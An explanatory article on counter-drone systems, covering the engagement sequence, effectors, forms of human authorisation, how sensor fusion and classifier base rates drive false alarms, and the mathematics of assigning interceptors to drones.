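# Counter-drone systems that choose their own tactics, and whether people can still authorise each engagement

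## What does a counter-drone system do, and which of its decisions can be automated?

A counter-drone system (also counter-UAS, from "unmanned aircraft system") is a set of sensors, software and effectors that detect, track, identify and stop unmanned aircraft. An effector is whatever acts on the drone, such as a jammer, laser, microwave weapon, gun, missile, net or interceptor drone. Armies place these systems around bases and carry them to the front. Police forces, border agencies and prisons want them too. *One year in, America’s counter-drone task force* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an FBI official, Bryan Stevens, as saying that soldiers in the Middle East and police in New Jersey sometimes face the same model of drone, which anyone can order online.

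In the United States the lead body is Joint Interagency Task Force 401 (JIATF-401), which the Pentagon set up in August 2025 in place of an older office for countering small drones. Its director, Brigadier General Matthew Ross, reports to the deputy secretary of war. According to ExecutiveGov, Ross can approve up to $50 million for each counter-drone effort, and the task force has awarded ten contracts with a combined ceiling of $4.15 billion for its programme to protect domestic sites. It also tests equipment to a common standard and runs a marketplace where other agencies can find what has passed. In July 2026 it published *Small Drones, Big Problems*, a 90-page handbook for soldiers, federal agencies and local police. It is an orientation text rather than doctrine, and it takes a position on how much of the work software should do.

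### One engagement, step by step

Suppose a small quadcopter is flying toward a base. Small drones typically fly at 100 to 500 feet and 20 to 45 miles per hour, with a range of one to ten miles, according to the handbook figures set out in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Small Drones, Big Problems*. At 45 miles per hour, the quadcopter covers a kilometre in about 50 seconds.

The first step is to detect it. Radar gives range, direction and speed. Cameras and infrared sensors can confirm a shape or a source of heat, microphones pick up motors and propellers, and radio receivers intercept the signals between the drone and its operator. No single type of sensor is fully reliable, according to the US Department of the Army's *Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System (C-UAS)* (2023), a doctrine manual for brigades and smaller units, so defenders layer several. (The Army issued a newer edition in May 2025.)

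Next the system builds a track, a running estimate of one airborne object's position and motion. The Army manual distinguishes a location, which reports where an object is at one moment, from a track, which compiles those reports over time. A track does not yet identify the object, which could be a bird. The task force treats following objects and pointing more sensors at them as routine work that software can do.

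Identification classifies the object as friendly, neutral or hostile. Positive identification relies on features of the object itself, such as its number of rotors, its radio emissions or the reply of a friendly aircraft's transponder. Procedural identification relies on place, height, heading and time, so a drone that keeps to an agreed corridor at the agreed hour is probably friendly. The Army prefers positive identification and expects units to combine the two. Both are difficult with small drones, because both sides may fly the same model and many friendly drones carry no transponder. Identification can also be slow. In December 2023, unknown drones flew over Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia on and off for 17 days, and the base had to relocate F-22 fighters before officials could work out what the drones were, who was flying them and why.

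If the quadcopter looks hostile, someone has to decide what to do. According to the Army manual, "Decide is actually two decisions": whether to engage at all and, if so, by what method. The first depends on the rules of engagement and the situation. A drone photographing a fence may call for a patrol to find its operator. Ross described such a case to CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published at West Point, in which a team located the control station and caught the individual. The second decision, the choice of effector, depends on the drone's distance, height and speed, which effectors are available, and what lies beneath the drone.

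The next step is execution. A jammer crew has to keep jamming until the drone is inoperable. An interceptor drone has to fly a pursuit path, close in, and break off if something goes wrong. These steps also involve choices, which are part of what air defenders call tactics: which track to engage first, which effector to use, what path to take, and when to stop.

Last, a person or a machine checks the result, by eye or from sensor data. If the drone is still flying, the operator assigns another effector, and repeats this until the drone is down or has reached its target. A downed drone may still carry explosives, so the Army calls in a disposal team.

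Official publications divide this sequence differently. A pocket guide that JIATF-401 issued in 2026 has four steps, according to Task & Purpose's *Military publishes handbook*: detect, track and identify, defeat, and report. The guide does not make the decision to engage a separate step. That decision falls somewhere between recognising a drone as hostile and bringing it down, and most of the argument about automation concerns that part of the sequence.

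### What can stop the drone

The ranges below are order-of-magnitude estimates, because actual ranges vary greatly with the model, its power, the weather and the terrain. A drone with "no radio link" flies a stored route, steers by recognising images, or receives its commands through an optical fibre that it unspools behind it.

| Effector | How it stops a drone | Rough range | Works with no radio link? |
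|---|---|---|---|
| Radio jammer | Drowns the control link in noise | Hundreds of metres to several kilometres | No |
| Satellite-navigation jammer or spoofer | Blocks or falsifies the drone's position fix | Hundreds of metres to several kilometres | Only if it navigates by satellite |
| Cyber takeover | Seizes the control link and lands the drone | Hundreds of metres to several kilometres | No |
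| Laser | Heats the airframe until it fails | One to a few kilometres, less in fog or dust | Yes |
| Microwave weapon | Overloads the electronics | Hundreds of metres to a kilometre or two | Yes |
| Gun | Hits it with bullets or fragments | Rifle: hundreds of metres; cannon: a few kilometres | Yes |
| Missile | Explodes on or near it | Several kilometres or more | Yes |
| Net | Tangles the rotors | Tens of metres from a ground launcher | Yes |
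| Interceptor drone | Rams it, nets it or explodes beside it | Several kilometres or more | Yes |

All of these methods have shortcomings in practice. A joint exercise at Eglin Air Force Base in October 2025 showed that jammers can have limited range, that drones can be hard to capture with nets, and that riflemen have difficulty hitting drones at night. According to the Army manual, small arms are ineffective at 3 kilometres. The physical methods also pose the greatest risk to bystanders, though a jammed drone can also crash on someone, and a jammer may interfere with friendly radios on the same frequencies.

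The handbook therefore puts shooting last. It recommends detecting the drone, denying it anything worth seeing or hitting, disrupting its flight, and only then defeating it. A fifth item, discipline, covers clear rules and rehearsed procedures. Small Wars Journal's *Rethinking Counter-UAS* (2026) presents this order as the handbook's central argument. The order matters for automation because a system that can only choose among weapons leaves out the cheaper options that come before shooting.

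### Two permissions

Suppose a watch officer at the base agrees that the quadcopter's track is hostile and presses a key to approve an engagement. The key press authorises engaging the quadcopter, but the software's setup determines whether it also lets the software choose how. In one configuration, the officer then picks the jammer. In another, the software picks an interceptor with an explosive charge, and the officer finds out only after the choice is made.

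Approving a target is separate from approving the effector used against it, though discussions of "human control" often treat the first approval as covering both. A person who would approve jamming might well refuse a missile, because the choice of effector determines whether the drone drifts down in a field or breaks up over a car park. The Army manual lists potential collateral damage among the factors commanders should weigh when they delegate either decision.

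Three arrangements of the two permissions are of practical interest: a person gives both, a person gives the first and software decides the second, or software decides both.

*Integrating Artificial Intelligence into C-UAS Systems to Match the Modern Warfare Advancements*, a 2025 article by Grigoraș and Mușat in the review of Romania's land forces academy, argues mainly for the middle arrangement. People would keep the authority to identify a track as hostile, with software helping them do it faster. Once a person had confirmed the target, the system would select a response by itself, oversee the interception and continue until the drone was neutralised, using several weapons against several drones at once. Grigoraș and Mușat consider human judgement to have been exercised already, when the person confirmed the target.

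The proposal is attractive because it reserves human attention for the question that people most want a human to answer. But the paper also describes the automated part as "completely free of human error" without citing any test or measurement, and the people who write the rules for choosing a weapon can get them wrong. Another problem is that the approval lasts "until neutralised". If the first effector misses and the system moves to another, nobody asks the officer again, so one approval covers a series of shots whose length and kind the officer did not know in advance. The approval also follows the track rather than the aircraft, so if the tracking software confuses the drone with something that passes close by, the approval transfers to the wrong object.

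### Three forms of human control

Engineers and soldiers usually describe the human role with three phrases about a "loop", the cycle from observation to action. More exact names help here because the roles differ in where in the cycle the person acts and what happens if the person does nothing.

- **Per-target approval** (human in the loop): nothing is engaged until a person approves that engagement. The sequence halts after identification and waits. If the officer is busy, the quadcopter keeps coming and the system holds its fire.
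- **Veto control** (human on the loop): the system engages unless a person stops it in time. The person's opportunity lies between the software's decision and the moment the effector acts, or a little later with an interceptor that can still break off. If the officer is busy, the system fires.
- **Pre-authorised engagement**: a person sets the area, period, target type and effectors in advance, and the system engages within those limits. The human decision comes before detection, perhaps hours before the quadcopter has taken off. Whether the officer is busy makes no difference.

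The third form resembles the weapon control status that commanders set in ordinary air defence, which determines when units may fire. Under "weapons hold" they fire only in self-defence or on orders from above. Under "weapons tight" they engage only drones that they have identified as hostile, and under "weapons free" any drone that they have not positively identified as friendly. A commander can attach a different status to a weapon, a block of airspace or a type of aircraft. So armies have long issued permission in advance and by category. But soldiers with that permission still look at the sky before they shoot, and may hold fire if something about the target seems odd. Software operating under "weapons free" engages anything that its classifier labels a drone and that it cannot match to a friend, so the central question becomes how often that label is wrong.

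A base can apply one form to the first permission and another to the second. The Romanian proposal amounts to per-target approval of the object combined with pre-authorised choice of the weapon. A base can also vary the form by effector, so that software may jam on its own but must wait for a person before it launches anything explosive. Grigoraș and Mușat lean this way, suggesting that future systems should move people from the loop to a supervisory role, with full autonomy possible where the effector poses minimal risk or the threat is severe. A mistake matters less when the effector poses minimal risk, but a severe threat is a reason to accept mistakes in order to act quickly, and it is likely to arise just when only a dangerous effector will work.

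### Why defenders want software to decide

Pressure to automate predates the current systems. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, of the Pentagon office that JIATF-401 later replaced, told reporters that his side had no authority to take the human out of the loop. ASDNews' *DOD Official Discusses Unmanned Aircraft Systems, Human Decision-Making, AI* (2021) reported his remark alongside the concern that a swarm might one day require decisions faster than one person can make them.

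Ross argues that as drones become cheaper, attackers can build more of them and send them in mass. According to the handbook's figures for the first phase of the US operation Epic Fury, the Shahed-136, an Iranian attack drone, accounted for 66% of Iran's counterattack operations between 28 February and 9 March 2026. The handbook also distinguishes drones that only arrive together from "intelligent" swarms, whose members divide up tasks and reposition without constant human direction. Either kind can become a saturation attack, in which more drones arrive at once than the defence can handle one by one.

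Manual operation is a bottleneck against such an attack. Grigoraș and Mușat describe operators who analyse each radar track by hand and activate each defensive system individually, while also watching over friendly aircraft and coordinating the rest of the battle. Even the US Army's Forward Area Air Defense command-and-control software, which they count among the most advanced, depends on manual steps. While the operator deals with one drone, others pass through the defences. This is plausible, but their article contains no operator timings or error rates, so it cannot show how many drones it takes to overload a crew, or whether software would make fewer mistakes.

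Defenders have to make more decisions in each attack as attackers give up the radio links that jammers target. For years defenders in the United States relied on detecting the control link and attacking it, which Ross says works very well on commercial drones and less well on modified ones. His answer is to "attack the physics of flight", since every drone has mass, something that keeps it aloft, and some sensor to find its way. But while a jammer can cover a whole band of frequencies and affect every drone receiving on it, a bullet, laser beam or interceptor has to hit one small moving target, so someone must assign it, aim it and judge the result for each drone.

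JIATF-401 limits software more tightly than the Romanian paper does. Its handbook says that artificial intelligence sorts and correlates more sensor data than a person could handle and flags anomalies, but does not decide what to engage; AI "does not counter drones. People do." The handbook separates automation, which covers routine tasks such as tracking, from autonomy, which it ties to rules of engagement, civilian risk and legal accountability. JIATF-401 expects to allow autonomy wider latitude in contested combat than in protecting sites at home. The handbook is fairly clear about who decides what to engage, but less clear about who decides how, since a machine forbidden to choose what to engage might still choose the weapon and conduct the attack. The task force is testing small interceptor drones with automatic target recognition and software that helps the pilot through the final attack.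 Ross points out that because the automation is in software, an update can make an interceptor more capable a year after the Army has bought it.

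## How does the system decide that an object is a hostile drone, and how often is it wrong?

A counter-drone system has to infer whether an object is hostile, because no sensor measures hostility. Its classifier (a program that sorts tracks into categories) uses echoes, radio signals, images and sounds to work out what the object probably is. How often the classifier is wrong depends on the sensors, its training, and how rare hostile drones are among everything else in the sky.

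### What each sensor measures

| Sensor | What it measures | What it can confuse with a drone | Where it struggles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | Reflected radio waves, which give range, direction, speed and a rough size | Birds, bats, balloons, windblown debris | Among buildings and slow-moving clutter |
| Radio-frequency receiver | Signals between a drone and its controller | A controller with no aircraft in the air, Wi-Fi | Drones with no radio link |
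| Camera (visible or infrared) | Shape, movement, heat | Birds, paragliders, distant light aircraft | Fog, rain, heat shimmer, obstacles |
| Microphone | The hum of motors and propellers | Ground vehicles, generators, light aircraft | Wind, noise, long range |

Radar usually detects an object first, because it covers long distances and works in the dark. But *A Variational Message Passing Framework for Multi-Sensor Multi-Object Tracking* (2026) explains that small drones return weak echoes and often fly slowly, which makes them hard to separate from clutter (unwanted echoes from trees, ground and waves). Many birds are about as small and slow. *An intelligent SCADA-integrated deep learning framework for bird-safe offshore wind farm operation* states that radar alone cannot reliably distinguish birds from drones, bats or debris.

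Spinning rotors can help radar distinguish a drone from a bird or a balloon. Each blade moves toward the radar and then away from it, which shifts the frequency of the echo up and down and leaves a pattern around the main return called a micro-Doppler signature. Flapping wings leave a different signature, and a balloon leaves none. *Intelligent Counter-UAV Threat Detection Using Hierarchical Fuzzy Decision-Making and Sensor Fusion* counts these signatures among radar's most important features for detecting drones. But they need a strong echo, so a weak echo with no blade pattern could come from a balloon or from a drone too far away for the pattern to show. *A 33 GHz Conformal Phased-Array Radar* uses a simple statistical model of how an echo fluctuates to represent a large bird in level flight, and the same model also fits a small hovering drone.

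A radio-frequency receiver detects that something is transmitting but does not decode the content, according to the JIATF-401 privacy guide described in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon counter-drone task force issues guidance on testing, federal surveillance laws*. It can therefore help to identify the type of control link, but not the pilot's intentions.

Operators generally use cameras to examine an object that another sensor has already found, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *JIATF-401 Issues Counter-Drone Sensor Guide Emphasizing Privacy Protections*. In a 4,000-pixel-wide image covering ten degrees of sky, a quadcopter 30 centimetres across and a kilometre away is only about seven pixels wide. A single camera also does not measure distance, so a small drone nearby and a light aircraft far off can look alike.

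Microphones pick up the blade-passing frequency, which is the number of blades on a rotor multiplied by its revolutions per second. A two-bladed rotor turning 6,000 times a minute hums at 200 hertz, with overtones at 400, 600 and so on. Engines and generators hum too, and *EchoHawk* (Shulman, 2026) models their hum as usually lower, with fewer strong overtones. Sound drops by six decibels with each doubling of distance, and air absorbs the high overtones first, so a distant drone loses some of the features that set it apart from a truck.

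### How fusion turns readings into a probability

Early single-sensor systems raised many false alarms, according to *Vision-Based Anti Unmanned Aerial Technology* (2025), so designers combined sensors. *Intelligent Multimodal Multi-Sensor Fusion-Based UAV Identification, Localization, and Countermeasures* (2025) describes three levels at which software can combine their data. Data-level fusion merges the raw measurements and preserves the most information. Feature-level fusion extracts features from each sensor's data, such as a blade pattern, and merges those. Decision-level fusion classifies the object separately from each sensor's data and then combines the results.

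Sensors also fill one another's gaps in coverage. In a flight experiment reported in *Fusion of Cellular ISAC and Passive RF Sensing for UAV Detection* (2025), the radar updated its position estimate every 0.25 seconds and a network of radio receivers every 3.88 seconds on average. But the radar stood in one corner of the field, and the receivers spread around the field were most accurate on the part of the route where the radar was least accurate. The experiment measured position errors and did not test whether combining their data can distinguish drones from birds.

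For classification, the usual logic is Bayes' rule. The software starts from prior odds that a track is a drone and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each sensor, meaning how many times likelier that reading is from a drone than from something else:

posterior odds = prior odds × radar ratio × microphone ratio

Suppose one track in ten is a drone, so the prior odds are 1 to 9. The radar shows a blade pattern that is 20 times as likely if the object is a drone, and the microphone picks up a hum that is 15 times as likely. Multiplying the prior odds by both numbers gives 300 to 9, or about a 97% chance that the object is a drone.

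The multiplication is valid only if, for any given kind of object, an error by one sensor does not make an error by the other more likely. A light aircraft violates this condition because its propeller produces both the blade pattern and the hum. If the hum adds no information once the radar has detected the blades, the odds are 20 to 9, a probability of 69%. Software that multiplies anyway will report 97%, even though its arithmetic is correct.

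### A drone, an unpermitted drone, a hostile drone

The label "hostile drone" combines three judgements. The first is that the object is a drone, for which blade patterns or overtones are direct physical evidence. The second is that nobody has permitted it to be there, which the system has to check by comparing the track with flight permissions, agreed corridors and identification signals. The third is that somebody intends harm with it, and the evidence for this is mostly indirect, such as a heading, a visible payload or a repeated visit.

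Systems that detect drones well may be little help in judging whether they are hostile. Vincent (2026), in *AFWERX moves to operationalize counter-drone analytics prototype as unauthorized incursions surge*, quotes Cory Siskind, whose company sells analysis software to Air Mobility Command, the US Air Force's transport arm. In Siskind's words, the command's question is, "is the drone careless, clueless, or criminal?" Careless and clueless pilots may have no permission to fly, but they mean no harm.

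Remote ID, a kind of radio number plate, helps establish whether a drone has permission to fly. The Federal Aviation Administration requires drones in US airspace to broadcast it. According to *Remote ID Spoofing-Aware Trajectory Planning for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026), a standard broadcast contains a serial number or session identifier, the position and altitude of both the drone and its control station, the drone's velocity, a timestamp and any emergency status. The control station's position may be the most useful item for a guard, who can use it to find and speak to the pilot.

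Crewed aircraft can identify themselves with a transponder, which answers a radar's interrogation with a code and usually an altitude. Many also broadcast their position. If that position matches a radar track, the track is very probably an airliner or a helicopter, and the system can set it aside. But some gliders, balloons and old light aircraft carry no transponder.

A missing Remote ID signal has many innocent explanations. A hobbyist may own an old or faulty drone, and US rules exempt the lightest recreational drones from Remote ID. The receiver may be too far away, or a building may block the signal. Suppose 1 in 500 drones near a site is hostile, and 95% of hostile drones and 20% of harmless ones broadcast nothing. Among 500 drones, about 100 harmless ones and one hostile one would be silent. Silence would therefore raise the probability that a drone is hostile from 0.2% to just under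 1%, which may justify pointing a camera at it but is very weak grounds for a stronger response.

A valid-looking signal does not prove that a drone is harmless either, because an attacker can broadcast a false identity or position. *TBRD* (2025) proposes an authentication scheme that would let receivers check who sent a message, and reports signing each message in 10 milliseconds, compared with 1.2 seconds for ordinary digital signatures. *μDopplerTag* (Yerushalimov and Vovchuk, 2026) proposes stickers on the rotor blades that give each permitted drone a recognisable radar return. Both proposals would strengthen the evidence that a cooperative drone is permitted, but a drone without the authentication or the stickers would remain as ambiguous as a silent one is now.

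### What recent tests found

The best-documented recent test of radio detection is a George Mason University study, *Controller-Only False Confirmation in Passive RF UAV Link Detection* (Upadhyay, Paudyal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recorded three consumer drones (a DJI Phantom 3, a Hubsan H501S and a DJI Mavic Mini) over twenty rounds in three indoor rooms, with the receivers about two metres away. Their detector adds up log-likelihood ratios across slices of the radio spectrum. They first trained it to distinguish a drone linked to its controller from background signals. It confirmed 59 of 60 linked drones and raised no false alarms in 20 background scans.

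The team then tested the detector on 60 scans in which the controller was on but the aircraft was off. It reported a linked drone in 30 of them. (The paper's breakdown by model adds up to 27, so one of its figures is wrong.) Most published studies include no such scans, and a high score against background signals doesn't show whether a detector makes this mistake. When the team added controller-only scans to the training and capped the tolerated error, false confirmations fell from 35% to 5%. But detection of real links also fell, from 90% to 40%, and the detector gave no decision on 42% of all scans. Most of the drop in detection came from the Phantom. On the Hubsan and the Mavic together, the detector confirmed 97.5% of links and made 2.5% false confirmations, with or without the cap.

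Range is the obvious weakness of this test, since a receiver two metres from a drone gets a far stronger signal than one a kilometre away. The same problem affects some radar results. *Modular Performance Analysis of a Cascaded TDM-MIMO FMCW Radar* reports that the classifier labelled 99% of birds correctly and called no drone a bird, but those figures assume a strong echo. The radar's maximum range is 40 metres, which a drone at 45 miles per hour crosses in two seconds. The classifier also did poorly at telling drones apart, labelling only 47% of the larger quadcopters correctly. This matters more than its accuracy on birds for a base that has to pick out a hostile model among its own drones.

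To study detection by sound, Shulman used 19,275 one-second clips, of which 2,420 contained drones. With the threshold set to allow false alarms on 1% of the other clips, a neural network detected 93.8% of the drone clips, and a simpler method detected 72.3%. Shulman also found a flaw in how people commonly use this dataset. The clips are cut from much longer recordings, so a random split puts neighbouring slices of one recording into both training and test, and the classifier can score well by recognising the recording. When he kept each recording on one side of the split, the simpler method's detection rate at 5% false alarms fell from 93.7% to 87.5%. Even the corrected figures rest on harmless sounds from general sound libraries and a speech collection, so they don't show how well the methods would work at an airbase at night.

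At least one camera system has been tested outdoors with real birds. *BirdRecorder's AI on Sky* (2025) describes a system that shuts down wind turbines when birds of prey approach. Its classifier, trained on 680,000 annotated images, had a reported accuracy of 98.2%, with 1.1% false positives (other objects called birds) and 0.7% false negatives (birds called something else). These figures add up to 100%, so the errors are apparently shares of all test images rather than rates for each class. In a counter-drone system, calling another object a bird could mean missing a drone, and calling a bird something else could mean treating it as a drone. Paragliders from a nearby airfield increased the errors. The classifier also only classifies objects that an earlier stage has detected, and that stage found on average 62.4% of the objects it should have.

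A test of a complete multi-sensor system is harder to find. *DroneShield-AI* (2026) combines radio, sound and image detectors, but they were trained on three unrelated public datasets. Because the datasets contain no simultaneous recordings of the same drone, the paper gives no accuracy for the combined system. The sound detector reached 98.12% accuracy, but a crude method using four statistics reached 93.25% on the same clips, because the drone and non-drone audio came from such different sources.

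Simulations can at least test a system in different surroundings. *Wireless Networks That See* (2026) models mobile-phone networks that double as radar, with five drones in each scene. In randomly generated surroundings, a series of plausibility checks cut false outputs from about 31 per scene to 0.3, but also lowered the detection rate from 97.5% to 94.4%. In more realistic scenes built from maps, the same checks left 1.9 false outputs per scene and a detection rate of 80.6%. That is about six times as many false outputs and over three times as many missed drones as in the random surroundings.

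*Securing the Skies* (2025), a survey of the field, finds that results are hard to compare because experimenters use inconsistent protocols. Some image datasets contain no birds, so *SimD3* (2026) adds eight bird models and unlabelled flocks to its synthetic scenes. The published tests indicate that classifiers can separate drones from many other objects when the signal is strong and those objects resemble the ones in the training data. None of the tests establishes an error rate for a working site.

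### What JIATF-401 asks evaluators to record

JIATF 401's *Common Criteria for CUAS Characterization (C4)* (2026) is meant to make military tests comparable. The task force describes the Pentagon's existing test records as "data-rich but information-poor". It released a summary in March 2026 and later the full unclassified version, as announced in the Department of War's *JIATF 401 Publishes Testing and Evaluation Criteria*. Evaluators first applied the standards at Project Flytrap 5.0, an exercise in Lithuania with more than 20 systems, according to the Department of War. CEN's *Unmanned aircraft systems* (2024) is a similar European test method, built around scenarios such as prison and airport security.

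For the part of the sequence before anyone fires, the American criteria list these measures:

- **Detection:** the share of hostile drones detected, the ranges at which detection first occurs, and the number of false detections per unit of time.
- **Tracking:** the share of detected drones that the system tracks, the percentage of time it holds a stable track, and the error in position.
- **Classification and identification:** the share of small drones classified correctly, the share identified correctly by type or model, the share identified incorrectly, and the range and time at which correct identification occurs.

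The document leaves pass marks to the evaluators, who choose the criteria relevant to their test and must write down a minimum and a desired value for each key requirement before it begins. This at least stops them from picking a flattering threshold afterwards. They are also supposed to test in surroundings like those where the system will work. According to the document, results from an open desert range create "a dangerous false sense of security", while Wi-Fi and mobile-phone signals in populated areas can cause high rates of nuisance alarms.

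However, every classification measure in the list is a share of small drones, and none gives the share of birds, aircraft or permitted drones that the system wrongly calls hostile. The number of false detections per hour is a partial substitute, but it depends on how busy the sky was. A classifier that wrongly flags one harmless object in 1,000 will produce ten false alarms a day where 10,000 such objects pass a day, and one every twenty days where 50 pass. The sample test matrix also contains only drones flying surveillance or attack missions, so an evaluator who wanted to know how the system treats a permitted delivery drone would have to add one.

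### Two hostile drones among 10,000 tracks

The base rate is the share of all tracks that really are hostile drones. The following illustration uses invented numbers to show its effect on the same classifier at two places. The classifier flags 99% of hostile drones and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else, a lower false-positive rate than any of the studies above could demonstrate.

| | City site, one day | Battlefield, one raid |
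|---|---|---|
| All tracks | 10,000 | 500 |
| Hostile drones | 2 | 200 |
| Hostile drones flagged | 1.98 | 198 |
| Other tracks flagged | about 10 | 0.3 |
| Chance that a flagged track is hostile | about 17% | over 99% |

In general, with base rate *b*, detection rate *d* and false-positive rate *f*:

P(hostile, given a flag) = *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*))

In the city, harmless tracks outnumber hostile ones by about 5,000 to 1, so a false-positive rate of one in 1,000 produces about ten false alarms a day, compared with two real detections. Software that engaged every flagged track would attack those ten harmless objects too. For 99% of flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to one in 500,000.

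Current tests are too small to demonstrate such a rate. If a classifier makes no mistakes on *n* independent harmless objects, an evaluator can claim with 95% confidence only that its error rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes 3,000 harmless objects without a mistake, and showing that it is below one in 500,000 takes 1.5 million, whereas Upadhyay and colleagues had 20 background scans.

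Published scores can hide this because drones make up a far larger share of test sets than of objects in the sky. The radio detector in *DroneShield-AI* has an F1 score of 0.992, where 1 is perfect. It missed 13 of 1,776 recordings with drones and raised 14 false alarms in 384 without, a false-positive rate of 3.6%. At that rate, the city site would have about 365 false alarms a day for two hostile drones. This estimate is rough because the rate was measured per recording, not per track. *AVID* (2026), a dataset of colour and infrared images of tiny birds and drones, calculates an upper limit on classification error, which it distinguishes from an observed detector error rate, by assuming that birds and drones are equally common. With an even mix, a flag from the classifier in the illustration would be right 99.9% of the time.

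Two hostile drones a day is also a pessimistic guess for most sites in peacetime. Siskind told Vincent that the head of US Northern Command counts one to two incursions a day at military installations, apparently at all of them combined, and that figure includes careless hobbyists. If the city site had one hostile drone a month, there would be about 300 false alarms for each true one.

On the battlefield the base rate of hostile drones is higher, so a flagged track is more likely to be hostile. Missed drones become the more pressing error, because the same 1% miss rate lets two of 200 attackers through in a single raid. But the 0.1% false-positive rate is unlikely to hold there. It is an average over all the non-hostile objects in the sky, and at a front these include friendly drones, sometimes of the same model as the enemy's. Suppose that 100 of the 300 non-hostile tracks are friendly drones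 and that the classifier wrongly flags 10% of them. A flagged track is still hostile 95% of the time, but ten of the defenders' own drones are marked for attack. The base rate also falls sharply once the raid ends, while the software's settings stay the same. The rules that assign weapons must determine what to do about a track that is 17% or 95% likely to be hostile, based on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

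### When errors are not independent

An obvious remedy for the city site is to add a second sensor and flag a track only if both sensors classify it as hostile. If the second sensor has the same error rates as the first and their errors are independent, false alarms fall from ten a day to one every hundred days, and more than 99% of flagged tracks are hostile. If the second sensor also flags one in ten of the objects that the first wrongly flags, there is still about one false alarm a day, and 66% of flagged tracks are hostile. If it flags half of them, 28% are. Nearly all the benefit depends on how often both sensors make the same mistake, which cannot be worked out from their separate error rates.

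Several sensors can report the same false object for physical reasons. *When Weak Reports Matter* (2026) examines networks in which several radio stations look for drones together. A signal that bounces off a flat surface on its way to a drone and again on its way back appears to come from a mirror-image drone behind the surface, and several stations can place this phantom at the same spot. Moving objects other than drones can also produce matching false reports. In 16 scenes with three such objects each, 12 of the 48 objects (25%, with an uncertainty range of roughly 10% to 42%) drew enough matching reports to count as confirmed at that stage of processing. These stations are all the same kind of sensor. Pairing sensors that have less in common, such as a radar and a camera, is a sensible way to reduce shared errors, but a bird-shaped drone or a light aircraft may still mislead both.

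A second scan with the same sensor helps even less. In the George Mason test, the detector gave a false confirmation for the Phantom's controller in 19 of 20 rounds and for the Mavic's in 2 of 20. The errors depended mostly on the model of controller, so a repeat scan of a Phantom controller would most likely repeat the mistake. The overall false confirmation rate of about one in two therefore doesn't mean that a second scan would halve the errors.

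When errors are correlated, false alarms also tend to arrive in clusters. The long-run average is still ten a day, so the 17% still holds over a year. If the errors were independent, a day with more than 20 false alarms would occur less than once a year. Suppose instead that most errors come from flocks of birds, and that every tenth day a flock fools the classifier and produces 100 false tracks. The other nine days are quiet, but on the tenth the screen shows what appear to be 100 hostile drones arriving together. A saturation attack looks the same, and defenders are most inclined to let software fire without human approval in that situation.

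Attackers can deliberately look for disguises that the system misidentifies. In *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026), language models command defending drones and are given pictures of the intruders, including some drones built from taxidermied birds. A low-cost model mistook one of these for a real bird, while a more capable model recognised that it was artificial. The low-cost model recognised another as artificial, so this kind of disguise does not always work. But an attacker needs only one version that works, and can use it on every drone in a raid of 200. Defenders cannot predict how many of those 200 they will detect from a 99% detection rate measured on undisguised drones.

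## How does software choose which drone to engage, and with what?

Once a classifier has labelled the tracks, software has to divide a limited number of effectors among them. Researchers call this the weapon-target assignment problem and have worked on it since the 1950s. The standard mathematics assumes that every target is an enemy. This simplifies the calculation but leaves out the decision whether to engage at all, which is the first of the two permissions an officer gives.

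### Two drones and two interceptors

Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues (2003), in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem*, set out the usual form of the problem. For a defender facing several drones, it is:

minimise Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

- Vⱼ is the damage that drone *j* will do if it gets through.
- pᵢⱼ is the probability that one effector of type *i* stops drone *j*.
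- xᵢⱼ is the number of effectors of type *i* that the defender uses against drone *j*. The software chooses these numbers and takes everything else as given.
- Π multiplies over the types of effector, and Σ adds over the drones.

The product is the chance that a drone survives everything the defender sends at it. Multiplying that chance by V gives the expected damage from that drone, and the sum is the expected damage from the whole attack. Each xᵢⱼ must be a whole number, and the defender cannot use more effectors of a type than it has.

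Suppose two drones are approaching and the defenders have two interceptors, each with a 70% chance of stopping the drone it attacks. The first drone threatens damage of 10, on whatever scale the defenders use, and the second threatens 4. Sending one interceptor at each drone leaves an expected loss of 10 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.3 = 4.2. Sending both at the first drone leaves 10 × 0.09 + 4 = 4.9, so the defenders should split them. If the second drone threatens only 2, splitting the interceptors leaves 3.6 and sending both at the first drone leaves 2.9, so both should go to the first drone.

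A second interceptor sent at the first drone prevents only 10 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 2.1 of damage on average, because the first interceptor will usually have stopped that drone already. Sending it at the second drone instead prevents, on average, 70% of the damage that drone threatens, so the two plans tie when that damage is 3.

Software can do this arithmetic almost instantly, but somebody has to decide how much a hangar or a fuel store is worth, usually before the attack. No sensor can measure the 10, the 4 or the 2. Lowering one of these values from 4 to 2 changes the plan from opposing both drones to leaving one unopposed. An officer who then approves two interceptors against the first drone also accepts that the second will be unopposed, perhaps without realising it.

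The formula also assumes that interceptors fail independently, the same assumption that causes problems when software combines sensors. Two interceptors with the same seeker may miss the same drone for the same reason. If the second always misses when the first does, the chance that both miss is 30% rather than 9%, and the second adds nothing.

### Why large attacks need approximations

If each of four effectors engages one of 50 drones, there are 6.25 million possible plans. With 20 effectors and 20 drones, there are about 10²⁶. Lloyd and Witsenhausen showed in 1986 that the general problem of assigning weapons to targets is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every case in time that grows only as a power of the problem's size.

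That result concerns the worst cases, and exact methods have improved a great deal. In 2003 Ahuja and colleagues could find the best plan for up to 80 weapons and 80 targets, and nearly the best for 200 of each within a few seconds. *Solving Large‐Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch‐Price‐And‐Cut* (Bertsimas and Paskov, 2025) reports a method that handles 10,000 weapons and targets on a laptop and solves exactly, in seconds, problems that used to take hours. Software at a base with a few dozen effectors could therefore probably compute the best plan for a single moment, if it had all the values and probabilities.

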